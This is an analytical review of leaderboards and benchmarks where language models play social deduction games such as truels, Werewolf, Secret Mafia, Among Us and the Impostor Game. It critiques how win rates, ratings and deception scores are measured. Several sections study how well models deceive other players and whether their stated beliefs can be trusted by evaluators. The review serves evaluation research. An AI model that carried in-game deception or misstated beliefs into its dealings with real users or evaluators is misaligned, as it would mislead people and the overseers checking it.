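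The project explains the results by saying that GPT-OSS managed in short games because luck matters more in them, while manipulation helped Gemini win long ones. But luck alone should have moved every model's win rate towards 25%, and GPT-OSS won two-thirds of the short silent games, in which models could not talk to each other. Manipulation through conversation also cannot explain why Gemini won 70% of the long silent games.

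Some models may instead have lost track of the board. One person who played against Kimi K2 reported in a comment on the forum post that it kept inventing who held which chips and announced eliminations that hadn't happened. Other visitors to the public version reported error messages and a donation step that wouldn't proceed, and the project acknowledges that the AI players sometimes got stuck. It isn't clear how much these faults affected the games between models. But a longer game gives a confused player more chances to make mistakes, so a model could do much worse in long games even if no opponent outwitted it or formed an alliance against it.

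The commenter also pointed out that Gemini's opponents were three small open models, which were weak competition. The same four models played every game, so we can't tell whether one model's odds against another depended on which other models were playing. The results do show that a win rate can change a great deal with the length of the game and whether players can talk.

### When a person joined the table

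The project later opened the game to the public, and in 605 completed games one person faced three AI players. The person won 88.4% of these games. In the private notes that models could write, Kimi K2 described the logic of the truel exactly, observing that players usually "form temporary alliances to target whoever appears strongest". But the models did not unite against the person. When an AI player captured a pile and attacked a rival's chips, the rival was another AI player 86% of the time and the person 14%.

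A model that chose its victims at random from its three rivals would attack the person about a third of the time. That baseline is approximate because the chips in a captured pile limit the choice of victim, but the models certainly didn't team up against the player who was beating them. In a note from the earlier games, in which only models played, Gemini proposed the opposite plan, which was to ally with one rival to remove a weak one and then betray the ally.

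The 88.4% may be too high if people tended to quit games they were losing. Visitors started 6,047 sessions and finished about a tenth of them. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* argues that people weren't quitting because they were losing, since the person had already been knocked out in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But someone can see a loss coming and leave before it happens, and 98% of those who quit after at least one turn left before any player was out.

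The same account concludes that "being ignored is the best strategy". Qwen3 had the highest win rate of the AI players against people, 9.4%, and received only 3.9% of the people's attacks, while Kimi K2 received 51.1%. Most of that difference reflects how often each model played. In the games with a listed line-up, Kimi K2 filled about 55% of the AI seats, often all three at once, and Qwen3 about 6%. People therefore attacked Kimi K2 roughly in proportion to how often they met it, and Qwen3 somewhat less than that. Qwen3's win rate is also based on only about nine wins.

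## Werewolf and Mafia leaderboards, in which models play in teams

Villagers win or lose as a team, so only the werewolves gain when a strong villager dies. Being strong should therefore put a villager at some disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the best shot faces in a truel (a three-way duel).

### What a night kill costs a strong villager

Suppose a sharp villager adds 10 percentage points to its team's chance of winning, compared with an average player, as long as it survives the first night. If it dies that night, it adds nothing. The team has six members, counting the Seer and the Doctor, so if the werewolves pick a victim at random, the sharp villager survives five times in six:

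10 × 5/6 = 8.3 points

If the werewolves recognise it and kill it 60% of the time, it adds less:

10 × 0.4 = 4 points

Either way, the team is better off with this villager than without it, so night kills alone don't produce the strong form of the claim. They can produce the weak form, because a villager that adds only 6 points when spared, and attracts no special attention, contributes 5 points on average and looks better than the more skilled one.

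The 4-point figure is probably too low. Games on Kaggle Game Arena open with a night, before anyone has spoken, so the werewolves have to guess at their first victim unless the players' names reveal something. They can't target a villager for its skill until the second night, after it has already argued for a day. If half of a skilled villager's value comes from that first day, and the werewolves then kill it 60% of the time, it still adds 5.8 points. The werewolves may also kill it when they would otherwise have killed the Seer. And in a quarter of its games, a player is itself a werewolf and can't be killed at night.

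A wrong vote by the villagers does more harm than a night kill, because it also wastes a chance to exile a werewolf. With six villagers, two werewolves and a death every night, the villagers can exile one innocent player and still win, but not two. A strong player could therefore be worse for the villagers than an average one if they keep taking its skill as a sign that it is a werewolf.

### Rules that decide which side wins

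In September 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the largest study of team play, in which eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. The models were current in February 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

The researchers adjusted the rules before the tournament because the villagers had found a routine that was very hard to beat. The Seer announced itself at once, and the Doctor protected it every night. To test alternatives, they had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats, for 500 games under each set of rules:

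| Rules | Villagers win |
|---|---|
| Standard: random first speaker, ties broken at random, no limits on the Doctor | 73.4% |
| Doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% |
| As above, with a fixed speaking and voting order, and ties remove nobody | 60.6% |
| As above, but the order rotates, and the Doctor can't protect the same player twice running | 56.7% |

The limit on repeated protection targeted the Seer-and-Doctor routine most directly, but the villagers' win rate fell only four points when that limit was introduced, which could be chance in samples of this size. The win rate fell much further when the rules on ties and speaking order changed. Those two rules changed at the same time, so we can't separate their effects using these figures. The tie rule seems the likelier cause, because villagers now lose one of their few chances to exile a werewolf when a vote is tied.

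In other versions of the game, the werewolves win most games. In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both sides of a seven-player game with two werewolves, and the villagers won 28% of 50 games. With Qwen2.5-72B on both sides, they won 24%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' difficulty with incomplete and deceptive information. But the number of players must also matter, because with one villager fewer, a single wrong exile loses the villagers the game unless somebody blocks a night kill.

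### How Game Arena rates the models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues start from each model's win rate in each role. They then use these figures as payoffs in an imaginary game with three players. A "role player" picks a role, such as Seer, and two "model players" each pick one of the eight models. The first model player receives its model's win rate in that role minus the other's:

payoff to A = A's win rate in the role − B's win rate in the role

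The second model player receives the negative of the first model player's payoff. The role player receives the size of the gap between the two models, whichever is ahead, so it gains most by choosing roles in which their performance differs most.

The researchers then find a correlated equilibrium of this imaginary game. They avoid a Nash equilibrium because it might settle on a single role, which would give noise in that role's results too much influence. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a role and two models from a known distribution and privately tells each player what to choose, and nobody can gain by disobeying. Many distributions may qualify, so the researchers take the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread out, to keep as many models and roles in use as possible.

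A model's rating is its average margin over the opponents and roles that the mediator draws.

In an invented example with two models and two roles, model X wins 60% of its games as a werewolf and 58% as a villager, while model Y wins 45% and 57%. X is better in both roles, so both model players choose it. The gap between their choices is then zero in either role, so the role player has no reason to prefer either role, and the maximum-entropy rule makes the two equally likely. X's rating is zero. Y trails X by 15 points as a werewolf and 1 point as a villager, an average of 8, so its rating is −8. If both models played three-quarters of their games as villagers, a plain average would put Y only 4.5 points behind X.

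The researchers also adjust for uncertainty before solving the game. They treat each model's win rate as a bell curve and replace each pair of win rates with the probability that one model is really better than the other. Win rates of 60% and 50%, for example, become a 56% chance that the first model is better. Because the width of each curve comes from the variation in a single game, playing more games wouldn't move that figure much further from 50%. This adjustment probably helps explain why the final ratings are so close together.

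| Model | Game-theoretic rating | Elo | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | 151 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 | 0 |

The leader's rating is close to zero and all the others are negative, much as in the example, so the ratings are best read as how far each model is behind the leader. GPT-5 mini was weak in every role, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had particular trouble as the Seer. The researchers suspect that these two struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

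### Evidence against a serious distortion

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also treated the games as elections, in which a model that wins a game gets a vote over each rival that loses it. They ranked the eight models from these votes using several methods, including Elo ratings and a simple count of how many rivals each model beats. Every method produced the same order as the game-theoretic rating. The methods might have disagreed if alliances or targeting had distorted the results.

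They also found no cycles. A cycle occurs when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so no ranking fits all three results. To see how much this finding depended on the number of games, they drew random samples from their data. Samples as large as the full set averaged 0.05 cycles, but samples of 1,000 games averaged about two. A small tournament could therefore show cycles that are only noise.

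The "substitution index" tests more directly whether a strong player is a burden to its team. It compares the win rate of a group of models sharing a role, such as the two werewolves, with the win rate after one model replaces another. For a group C, let V(C) be the share of its games that the group wins. The index for replacing model *a* with model *b* is

S(a, b) = average of [V(C) − V(C with b in place of a)]

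over all the groups that contain *a*. The formula and the explanation in the study have opposite signs. As printed, a positive value means that *a* was the better teammate, while the text says that it means replacing *a* helps. The findings must follow the text, because otherwise the top-ranked model would come out as the worst teammate.

Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team's results in every role. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were also good replacements for most models, while GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally poor ones. The index uses final results, so it already includes any harm to the team from the extra attention a strong player attracts from the werewolves, and Gemini 3 Pro's net effect was still positive.

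The researchers also tried to rank pairs of models to see which worked well together, but the results were inconclusive. Of the 756 possible comparisons between pairs, 368 had no data. In 336 of those, the gap was unavoidable because the two pairs shared a model, and a comparison requires one pair to win and the other to lose.

### Why agreement isn't enough

These methods all use the same record of wins and losses, so none would reveal a bias in it. In the random truel with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, both Elo ratings and a count of rivals beaten would rank the worst shot first and the best shot last, with no cycles.

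A reversal of that kind is unlikely here because the results fit evidence from outside the games about the models' general ability. Gemini 3 Pro finished above Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 above GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus above Claude Sonnet. The two Grok models were too close to separate.

The win record could still understate the gaps in skill between models. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro was 800 Elo points ahead of GPT-5 mini at chess, which means winning about 99% of their games. In Werewolf, it was only 151 points ahead, which means winning about 70%. The true gaps may differ because the two games need different skills, but some narrowing is inevitable when a model fills one seat of eight and shares its result with teammates. This would happen even if the werewolves chose every victim at random, so a small lead in Werewolf isn't in itself a sign that rivals are targeting the leader.

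### Survival and voting accuracy

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried supplementing win rates with measures of how long players survive and how well they vote, but came to distrust both.

They found that the survival rate of important roles, such as the Seer and the werewolves, was around 50% for most models. They object that survival isn't the aim of the game. A villager's best move may be to expose a werewolf even if it gets killed doing so, and that would count as a failure under a measure that rewards survival.

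Voting scores barely distinguished the models, since every model identified opponents with about 65% precision and came close to the maximum score for successful votes. The researchers explain that capable models settle on a common target during the debate, because a player that votes alone may give away its role or what it knows. A vote can therefore reflect the group's decision rather than the voter's own belief. A model may work out who the werewolf is and still vote for somebody else to avoid revealing its own role. The margin and speed of victory also hardly differed between models.

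These are good reasons not to rank models by survival, but survival could still help show whom the werewolves target. If they targeted strong players, strong models should die sooner as villagers. The reported rate can't show whether this happens, because it combines roles with opposite risks. A strong model might survive longer as a werewolf, die sooner as the Seer, and still average 50%.

The researchers have released the full game records, so someone could count how often the werewolves kill each model on the villagers' side at night. The second night would be the best place to start, because the werewolves have heard everyone speak by then. If they chose at random among five remaining villagers, they would target each one 20% of the time. A higher share for the most capable models would show that the werewolves target stronger players.

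### Whom werewolves kill

Published data on night kills are scarce and mostly concern roles. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) examines a version of the game with a Jester, a player who tries to look suspicious. In every condition tested, the werewolves killed Doctors more often than ordinary villagers. Doctors are sensible targets, but the finding is a little puzzling because they nearly always protected themselves. The count may include failed attacks. The data don't show whether the werewolves preferred strong players within a role. In one condition, GPT-4.1's werewolves used four of their 18 kills on the Jester, so they didn't always pick the player who was best at finding them.

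Foaster reports a few anecdotes from its Werewolf benchmark, which has six players per game. According to its profile of GPT-5-mini, the werewolves often target the most inquisitive villager, through daytime votes rather than night kills. In one game, a villager called Iris asked everyone to explain their votes for mayor and pointed out that two players had voted for each other. Those two were werewolves, and they accused her of "aggressive pressure" in nearly identical terms, forced a tie, and used the mayor's casting vote to remove her.

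In another game, three villagers correctly accused a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its partner replied that they sounded like a "suspicious bloc", and the village voted out one of the three, who was the Seer. These players were eliminated because they made correct accusations openly. But in a third game, the werewolves on the first night attacked a player whom one werewolf, played by Kimi K2, described as relatively quiet.

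GPT-5's record as a werewolf suggests that looking strong isn't much of a handicap. According to Foaster, it always ran for mayor, nearly always won the election, and then controlled the debate by demanding evidence and consistency from the other players. Although it was the most conspicuous player, it had the highest rating as a werewolf, 1508, compared with 1242 for the next model. The villagers seem to have trusted it because it looked competent.

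In the games that Foaster describes, one model plays both werewolves and another plays the entire village. Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement for their main comparison. If all the villagers are copies of one model, the werewolves can't kill the strongest model on the team, which removes this source of distortion. However, such games don't show how well a model works with unfamiliar teammates.

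### Votes against weak players

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the clearest figures on daytime votes. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of five-player Werewolf with four AI players, drawn from the researchers' own system, CaM-Wolf, and four earlier ones. The last column below comes from separate seven-player games, in which each system had to guess the other players' roles:

| Player | Votes received per game | Win rate | Roles guessed correctly |
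|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3.45 | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| ReCon | 3.09 | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| SLA | 2.23 | 38.8% | 27.2% |
| LSPO | 0.46 | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| CaM-Wolf | 0.21 | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Humans | 0.31 | 45.2% | – |

The systems that were worst at guessing roles received the most votes, and the human players' votes followed the same order. This is the reverse of a truel, or three-way duel, in which the best shot is usually the main target.

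The win rates alone would prove little, since a player may lose because it attracts votes. The role guesses are more useful because they don't depend on the votes in these games, but they measure only one ability, and the differences between some of the systems are small. Still, nothing in these results suggests that players united against the best reasoner. Clumsy speakers probably just look guilty, in which case daytime votes exaggerate the differences between models, while night kills may shrink them.

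### Winning because somebody else failed

A model can also climb a leaderboard because other players can't follow the rules. In *MINDGAMES*, Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) audited a competition held for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Teams entered 944 AI agents in four games, including Secret Mafia, a six-player game with two mafia members, a Doctor, a Detective and two ordinary villagers.

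Of the 882 Secret Mafia games in the final stage, 444 (50.3%) contained at least one error. Most were invalid moves, and 45 were attempts to protect a player who was already out. The software silently corrects a faulty choice by the Doctor or the Detective, but a player that casts two faulty votes in a row is out of the game.

Losing one player this way can decide so small a game. After the first night, three villagers usually face two mafia members. If a villager then drops out for failing to vote properly, the sides are equal and the mafia wins before the village has caught anybody. Wang and colleagues found that games cut short by errors ended after fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to 12 in a normal game.

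The problem was worst in the division for small models, those with fewer than nine billion parameters. These were its top five agents, listed by team:

| Team | Games | Games in which it made an error | Games in which another player did | Games ended by another player's error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 | 73.1% |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 | 64.4% |
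| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 | 46.2% |
| Phoebus | 122 | 11 | 121 | 58 | 48.4% |
| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 111 | 92 | 53 | 13.6% |

Each of these agents played only one game in which no player made an error. A few error-prone agents may be responsible. The seven ranked agents in the division filled 798 seats, enough for 133 six-player games. If no other agents took part, the Phoenix agent played in almost every game. It made errors in 84% of its games.

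Wang and colleagues call this an "error-survival confound", meaning that agents can rank higher partly by outlasting players who fail. RLGaming's agent, the leader, won about 95 games. If it won all 61 games that ended because of another player's error, it won only about 34 of the other 69, or roughly half. This is the extreme case, because some of the failures were presumably by its own teammates and would have made it lose. Still, its 73% win rate could reflect anything from ordinary play with reliable formatting to real skill at deduction.

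The choice of ranking method also affected the order of the agents, unlike on Game Arena. In the division without a size limit, an agent that won 77.4% of its 53 games finished eighth under TrueSkill, one place below an agent that won 62.4% of its 85 games. Both samples were small, whereas on Game Arena eight models shared more than 250,000 seats.

Random role assignment can also skew win rates when an agent plays few games. Wang and colleagues found that agents did consistently better as mafia members than in the other roles. An agent that plays 50 games will be in the mafia in about 17 of them on average, but 20 would not be unusual. If the mafia won 72% of games, as GPT-4o's werewolves did against GPT-4o's villagers, three extra games in the mafia would raise the agent's overall win rate by nearly three percentage points.

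Wang and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for spotting unreliable leaderboards. If more than about 30% of games contain errors, and games that end early typically stop before half their normal length, the ranking reflects surviving other players' failures more than strategy. They recommend reporting error-free games separately. They have also released a fixed set of opponents that seldom break the rules, for new agents to play against.

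### Removals that have nothing to do with strength

Players sometimes vote each other out for reasons unrelated to guilt or skill. Carrot-Parsnip is a simple game in which four "Carrots" try to identify one "Parsnip" after three rounds of discussion. In early tests, the models tended to suspect whoever was due to speak last in the first round, because that player hadn't said anything yet, and often later voted that player out. Telling the models not to draw conclusions about players who were still waiting to speak seemed to solve the problem.

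If the speaking order is random, this kind of suspicion affects every model equally over many games, though it still makes results noisier and narrows the gaps between models. Game Arena rotates the first speaker and the first voter so that turn order doesn't favour any model.

Some systems let players bid for the chance to speak, so silence is partly a choice. In each of the seven games that GPT-4.1 lost as the Jester in *Triadic Werewolf*, it had bid too low to speak on the first day. Silence was a disadvantage because a Jester needs to attract suspicion. It might have protected a villager or a werewolf, although the models in Carrot-Parsnip treated silence as a sign of guilt.

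An unfamiliar style can also count against a player. In another Carrot-Parsnip test, four copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played with one copy of the older Claude Haiku 3. In 50 games with no Parsnip, where the right move was to remove no one, the group voted Haiku out five times and never removed a Grok. When Haiku was the Parsnip, the group caught it in 23 of 50 games, so it was mostly responding to deception. But a mild bias against outsiders doesn't average out as the effect of speaking order does, because a model with an unusual style faces that bias in every game.

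At least one team in the NeurIPS competition designed its agent with such reactions in mind. Revac_8, which finished first in Secret Mafia among the agents without a size limit, chooses a tone before it speaks. A villager can use the passive tone to avoid becoming a target. Revac_8 won 82.7% of its games in the final stage, while an earlier version that didn't choose a tone won 62.4%. The other tones include an aggressive one for putting pressure on suspects, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the passive one.

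## Measuring deduction and deception without relying on wins

A record of wins can't show whether a player fooled anybody. Researchers can find out by stopping the game at fixed points and asking the other players whom they suspect, a method called belief elicitation. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) used this method with language models in 8,718 games based on the video game *Among Us*. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, scores detection and deception separately, so researchers can check whether the models that win most are also the best at detecting or deceiving.

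### How AmongUs-X works

*Among Us* is a hidden-role team game. Four or five crewmates carry out tasks around a map of 14 rooms, while one or two impostors pretend to do the same and try to kill the crewmates. Players see only what happens in their own room. When somebody reports a body or presses the emergency button, the survivors hold a three-stage discussion and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if there are as many of them as living crewmates, or if time runs out before the tasks are done.

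Each player states the probability that each other player is an impostor, before each discussion and again just before the vote. Mirakhor combines these probabilities with the game record to calculate eight metrics. Detection, deception and survival are the most relevant here.

Detection measures how close a player's suspicions are to the truth. If *b* is the stated probability that another player is an impostor, and *y* is 1 if that player is one and 0 if not, then

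detection = 1 − average of (b − y)²

Suppose a crewmate in a five-player game assigns a 70% probability to the real impostor and 10% to each of the three other crewmates. The average squared error is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.03, so the crewmate scores 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.

An impostor's deception score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it during a meeting:

deception = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

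A negative score means that the crewmates suspected the impostor more after the discussion than before it.

The survival score combines *k*, the share of the crewmates that the impostor killed, with *s*, the share of the game for which it stayed alive:

survival = 2ks / (k + s)

The score reflects killing as much as survival. An impostor that kills half the crew and survives to the end scores 0.67, while one that survives without killing anyone scores zero.

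The other five metrics measure how far a speaker shifts the group's votes, how much listeners change their minds, whether teammates vote alike, whether players' claims about their movements are true, and how well teammates coordinate without talking privately.

In the first stage, 21 models played a total of 1,920 games, with each model controlling both sides. In the second, 20 of them played 6,798 games against other models, with one model controlling all the crewmates and another controlling all the impostors.

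### Ratings follow detection but barely follow deception

Mirakhor used the second stage to rate each model separately as a crewmate and as an impostor, then calculated the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deception | Impostor rating and survival |
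|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, from win rates | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Under all three methods, crewmates who detect well tend to have higher ratings, though the correlation is much weaker under Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill than under Elo. Under Elo, crewmates' ratings also correlated with how much they voted alike, at 0.83, slightly more strongly than with detection.

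Impostor ratings are only weakly related to deception under any of the methods. Survival is more closely related to the ratings, but it still accounts for only about 22% of the variation in Elo. It also has a built-in advantage as a predictor, because every kill brings the impostors closer to winning.

For crewmates, the equivalent score combines survival with completed tasks, and it correlates negatively with winning (−0.44). A crew that catches the impostor early probably leaves many tasks unfinished. Survival would therefore be a misleading measure of how good a crewmate is, much as Game Arena's researchers found in Werewolf.

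An impostor ranking like this one may still predict which models will win against the same pool of opponents, but it is poor evidence of how well a model deceives.

### How an impostor wins without deceiving anyone

With four crewmates and two impostors, the impostors need only two kills to win. If each impostor catches one crewmate alone and nobody reports a body in time, the game ends before anyone has to lie. A single impostor has to outlast three of the four crewmates, and each body it leaves may lead to a meeting.

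Results from games that models played against themselves show how much this matters. The last column gives the detection score, before anyone has died, of a crewmate who knows only the number of impostors and assigns every other player the same probability of being an impostor.

| Crewmates and impostors | Impostors win | Average detection score | Score without any clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
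| 5 and 1 | 7.7% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 and 2 | 54.4% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 and 2 | 34.8% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

A second impostor makes the impostors about eight times as likely to beat a crew of four. The table doesn't fully support Mirakhor's conclusion that "detection is solved but deception is not", because in games with two impostors the average crewmate did no better than someone with no clues.

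The models seem weak at deception. When they played themselves, all 21 had negative average deception scores, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167, so crewmates' suspicion of the impostor rose over a meeting by up to 17 percentage points on average. Mirakhor says that impostors win "without ever successfully deceiving anyone", but an average can't show that. The model that scored −0.005 had a standard deviation of 0.150 across meetings, so it probably lowered suspicion in nearly half of them.

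The score also underrates good liars. Crewmates share real evidence in a meeting, so their suspicion of a guilty player should rise even if that player lies well. An impostor whom nobody initially suspected can't score above zero, although it may have deceived everybody. A fairer test would be to replay the discussion without the impostor's statements and check whether the crewmates became more or less suspicious.

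The software also affects how well impostors can lie. After a kill, it chooses a false location for the impostor to claim, and at each meeting it offers three ready-made lies. If the impostor's speech contains a blunder such as a confession, the software makes the impostor try again. With this filter, 55% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% without it. The scores therefore measure how well a model picks and defends a lie more than how well it invents one. The software also checks claims about where players were and flags some of them to listeners as lies, which may be another reason suspicion kept rising.

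### One score for two roles

Models with higher detection scores as crewmates tended to have lower survival scores as impostors. Mirakhor reports a correlation of −0.62 between the two, but the scores listed for all 21 models give a weaker correlation of −0.48.

If this reflects a real trade-off, a single combined score would be misleading, because a model that is excellent as a crewmate and poor as an impostor could get the same total as one that is mediocre at both.

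But both scores come from games in which each model played itself. If a model is good at detection, its impostors face better detectors and do worse, so the correlation could be negative even if every model were equally good as an impostor. To show a real trade-off, Mirakhor would have to test all the impostors against the same crews.

The games between different models offer another argument for separate ratings. In 26 of 37 pairs, whichever model played the crewmates won more often. Mirakhor argues that a single number per model can't represent this. It can, if the rating formula also includes an advantage for the crew, just as chess ratings can allow for White's first move. The crewmates won about 73% of these games overall, or odds of roughly 2.7 to 1. If that is the crew's advantage between equals, then

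P(impostor A beats crew B) = a / (a + 2.7b)

and A needs 2.7 times B's skill number to win more than half its games as the impostor. Most pairs of models are closer than that, so the crew would usually win both ways round.

Separate ratings are still the safer choice, because they don't assume that a model is equally good at both roles.

### Can evaluators trust what models say they believe?

An impostor may have reason to lie about its suspicions, even to the software. This has little effect on the detection and deception results, because they use the answers of crewmates, who have no obvious reason to hide what they think. As a check, Mirakhor also asked the 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a yes-or-no question about each player and recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes". Using these probabilities instead changed the correlations by at most 0.04.

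Honest answers can still be inaccurate. A model's beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the players it gives a 70% chance of being impostors really are impostors. In the games between different models, the stated probabilities were off by about 0.9 percentage points on average, which Mirakhor takes as evidence that the probabilities are faithful.

That figure looks unreliable. Depending on the model, only 2% to 6% of the predictions in the underlying data are about a real impostor, although impostors should make up at least a fifth of the players a crewmate is judging. The data also contains about 620 predictions per game, compared with about 60 when the open-weight models played themselves. Most of the predictions may be duplicates or attached to the wrong players. With so few impostors in the data, a model that always answered "zero" would seem almost perfectly calibrated.

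The games that models played against themselves have a believable share of impostors, 29%. In these games, the stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, and the yes-or-no probabilities by 27. The models probably differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Mirakhor blames the errors on small samples, but Llama 3.1 8B had the largest error in its stated probabilities, 18 points, over 9,376 predictions, while GPT-5.4 Mini had the smallest, 2 points, over only 3,476.

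The main correlations don't seem to have the same data problem, because the detection scores imply much larger errors than the calibration data do. And the deception score compares the same crewmate's answers before and after a discussion, so a constant bias would cancel out.

Asking models about their beliefs might change how they play. A model that has just written down an 80% suspicion of another player may vote to stay consistent with it, or may reason more carefully than it otherwise would. Mirakhor tested the effects of the memory system, the speech filter and the debate format, but reports no comparison with games played without the belief questions. That comparison would be easy to run, and if crews ejected impostors equally often with and without the questions, this would be less of a concern.

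A correct belief also doesn't guarantee a sensible move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that correctly predict what another player will do but don't act on the prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly points to mismatches between what models observe, what they believe and what they do. A crewmate could therefore score well for detection and still vote for the wrong player.

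### How much 20 models can show

Thousands of games give a fairly precise score for each model, but the correlations are calculated from only 20 models. Mirakhor gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation between impostor ratings and deception, and 0.25 to 0.61 for the correlation with survival. These intervals come from resampling games and meetings while keeping the same models. If the 20 models are treated as a sample of language models in general, the intervals should be wider, at about −0.25 to 0.60 and 0.03 to 0.76. These wider intervals overlap so much that survival may not predict impostor ratings better than deception does.

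The claim that wins have almost nothing to do with deception also depends heavily on how one combines the results from different types of game. With one impostor, deception predicted ratings slightly better than survival did (0.36 against 0.35 with four crewmates, and 0.48 against 0.40 with five). With two impostors, survival was the better predictor (0.25 against 0.07, and 0.43 against 0.33).

The models also faced very different opponents. They played only 37 of the 190 possible pairings, and no open-weight model played any of the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Claude Haiku 4.5 played only against a version of itself that reasons before answering. The Elo figures come straight from win rates and don't account for opponents' strength. Bradley–Terry normally corrects for that, but it can't compare two groups that never play each other. This may partly explain why the correlation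 between crewmate ratings and detection varies so much with the method.

The strongest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.4, was too expensive to include in the second stage, and newer models, which may lie better, have since overtaken all the others. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had newer models play *Blood on the Clocktower*, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Patel saw evil players bluff creatively to carry out secret schemes, and good players uncover such schemes by reasoning together. These are impressions from watching games, so they don't contradict Mirakhor's averages, but they are a reason not to assume that current models deceive as poorly.

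### Testing models on positions from human games

Another approach is to test models without opponents. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) stops recorded games at decisive moments and asks models what they would do. The recordings cover more than 80 games with 48 human players from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf competition.

Song and colleagues object that a Werewolf player can win despite bad decisions if its teammates are strong, and that a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers without contributing much. Like Game Arena's researchers, they doubt that votes reveal what a player believes. They use what the most valuable player on the winning side did as their standard.

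The test has two parts. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about inferring roles, judging strategy, handling deception, persuading others and weighing alternatives. The second compares the model's votes with those of the most valuable player and tests whether the model can infer opponents' roles.

In one question, a werewolf posing as the Guard, a protective role, has to coordinate with its partners in front of everyone. The correct answer is to name the two remaining players with special powers as targets, which signals a partner to give itself up and end the day so that the killing can begin. The question has nine options, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. About half of the models scored below 0.50 on the whole test.

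Every model faces the same positions, so teammates, role assignment and hostile alliances can't affect its score. But nobody reacts to what the model says, so a persuasive speech and a clumsy one score the same if both express the chosen strategy.

The correct answers also depend on winning, because they are based on the moves of the most valuable player on the winning side. That player may have made a poor move that happened to work, or chosen one of several good moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and answers, which human annotators then checked, so the wrong options may be easier for some models to spot than for others.

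Researchers have built similar tests around Avalon, in which a good majority tries to complete quests and a hidden evil minority tries to sabotage them. *InMind* (2025) uses 30 complete human games, annotated with the players' strategies as they developed, to test whether models can follow an individual's style of reasoning. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a simplified Avalon with three good players and two evil ones, and connects what players say to why they say it, including what they think the others believe. The detection score in AmongUs-X compares a player's suspicions with the true roles without considering the reasons for them, so a crewmate can gain points for a lucky accusation and lose them for reasonably suspecting an innocent player.

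### Many games, few models

In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games with nine models, far more games than Mirakhor ran. In the game, called the Impostor Game, three of the four players receive the same word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who has the different one. Impostors' win rates ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%.

The models that were better at recognising the impostor tended to have better results, with a correlation of 0.61. But the p-value was 0.17, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up about one time in six if there were no real relationship. An ordinary test on nine models would give about 0.08, so Fu's figure may come from fewer models or a different test. Either way, finding out whether the relationship is real would take more models, since another 90,000 games with the same ones would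 barely help.

Fu found a much stronger correlation, 0.87, between a model's position in the network of votes and how effective its coalitions were. The two measures may overlap because of how they are defined, since a player who votes with the majority is both well connected and on the successful side. Speaking in the middle or at the end of a round lowered an impostor's chances by only about one percentage point.

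### What could cause the gap

All this is fairly good evidence that the players who win more aren't always better at a particular skill. *SocialGym* also supports this, since its models' overall game performance and their ability to keep secrets were related differently to existing benchmarks. But a gap between wins and skill doesn't show that rivals ganged up on the most skilled player.

Targeting strong players was impossible in AmongUs-X because every crewmate in a game was a copy of the same model. Something else, such as quick kills, uneven opposition or a flawed deception score, must explain why impostors' ratings had so little to do with deception. The tests on human games can't show targeting either, because nobody responds to the model's choices. Fu's correlation between recognition and results doesn't show whom voters targeted, although a positive correlation is hard to reconcile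 with the best players winning least.

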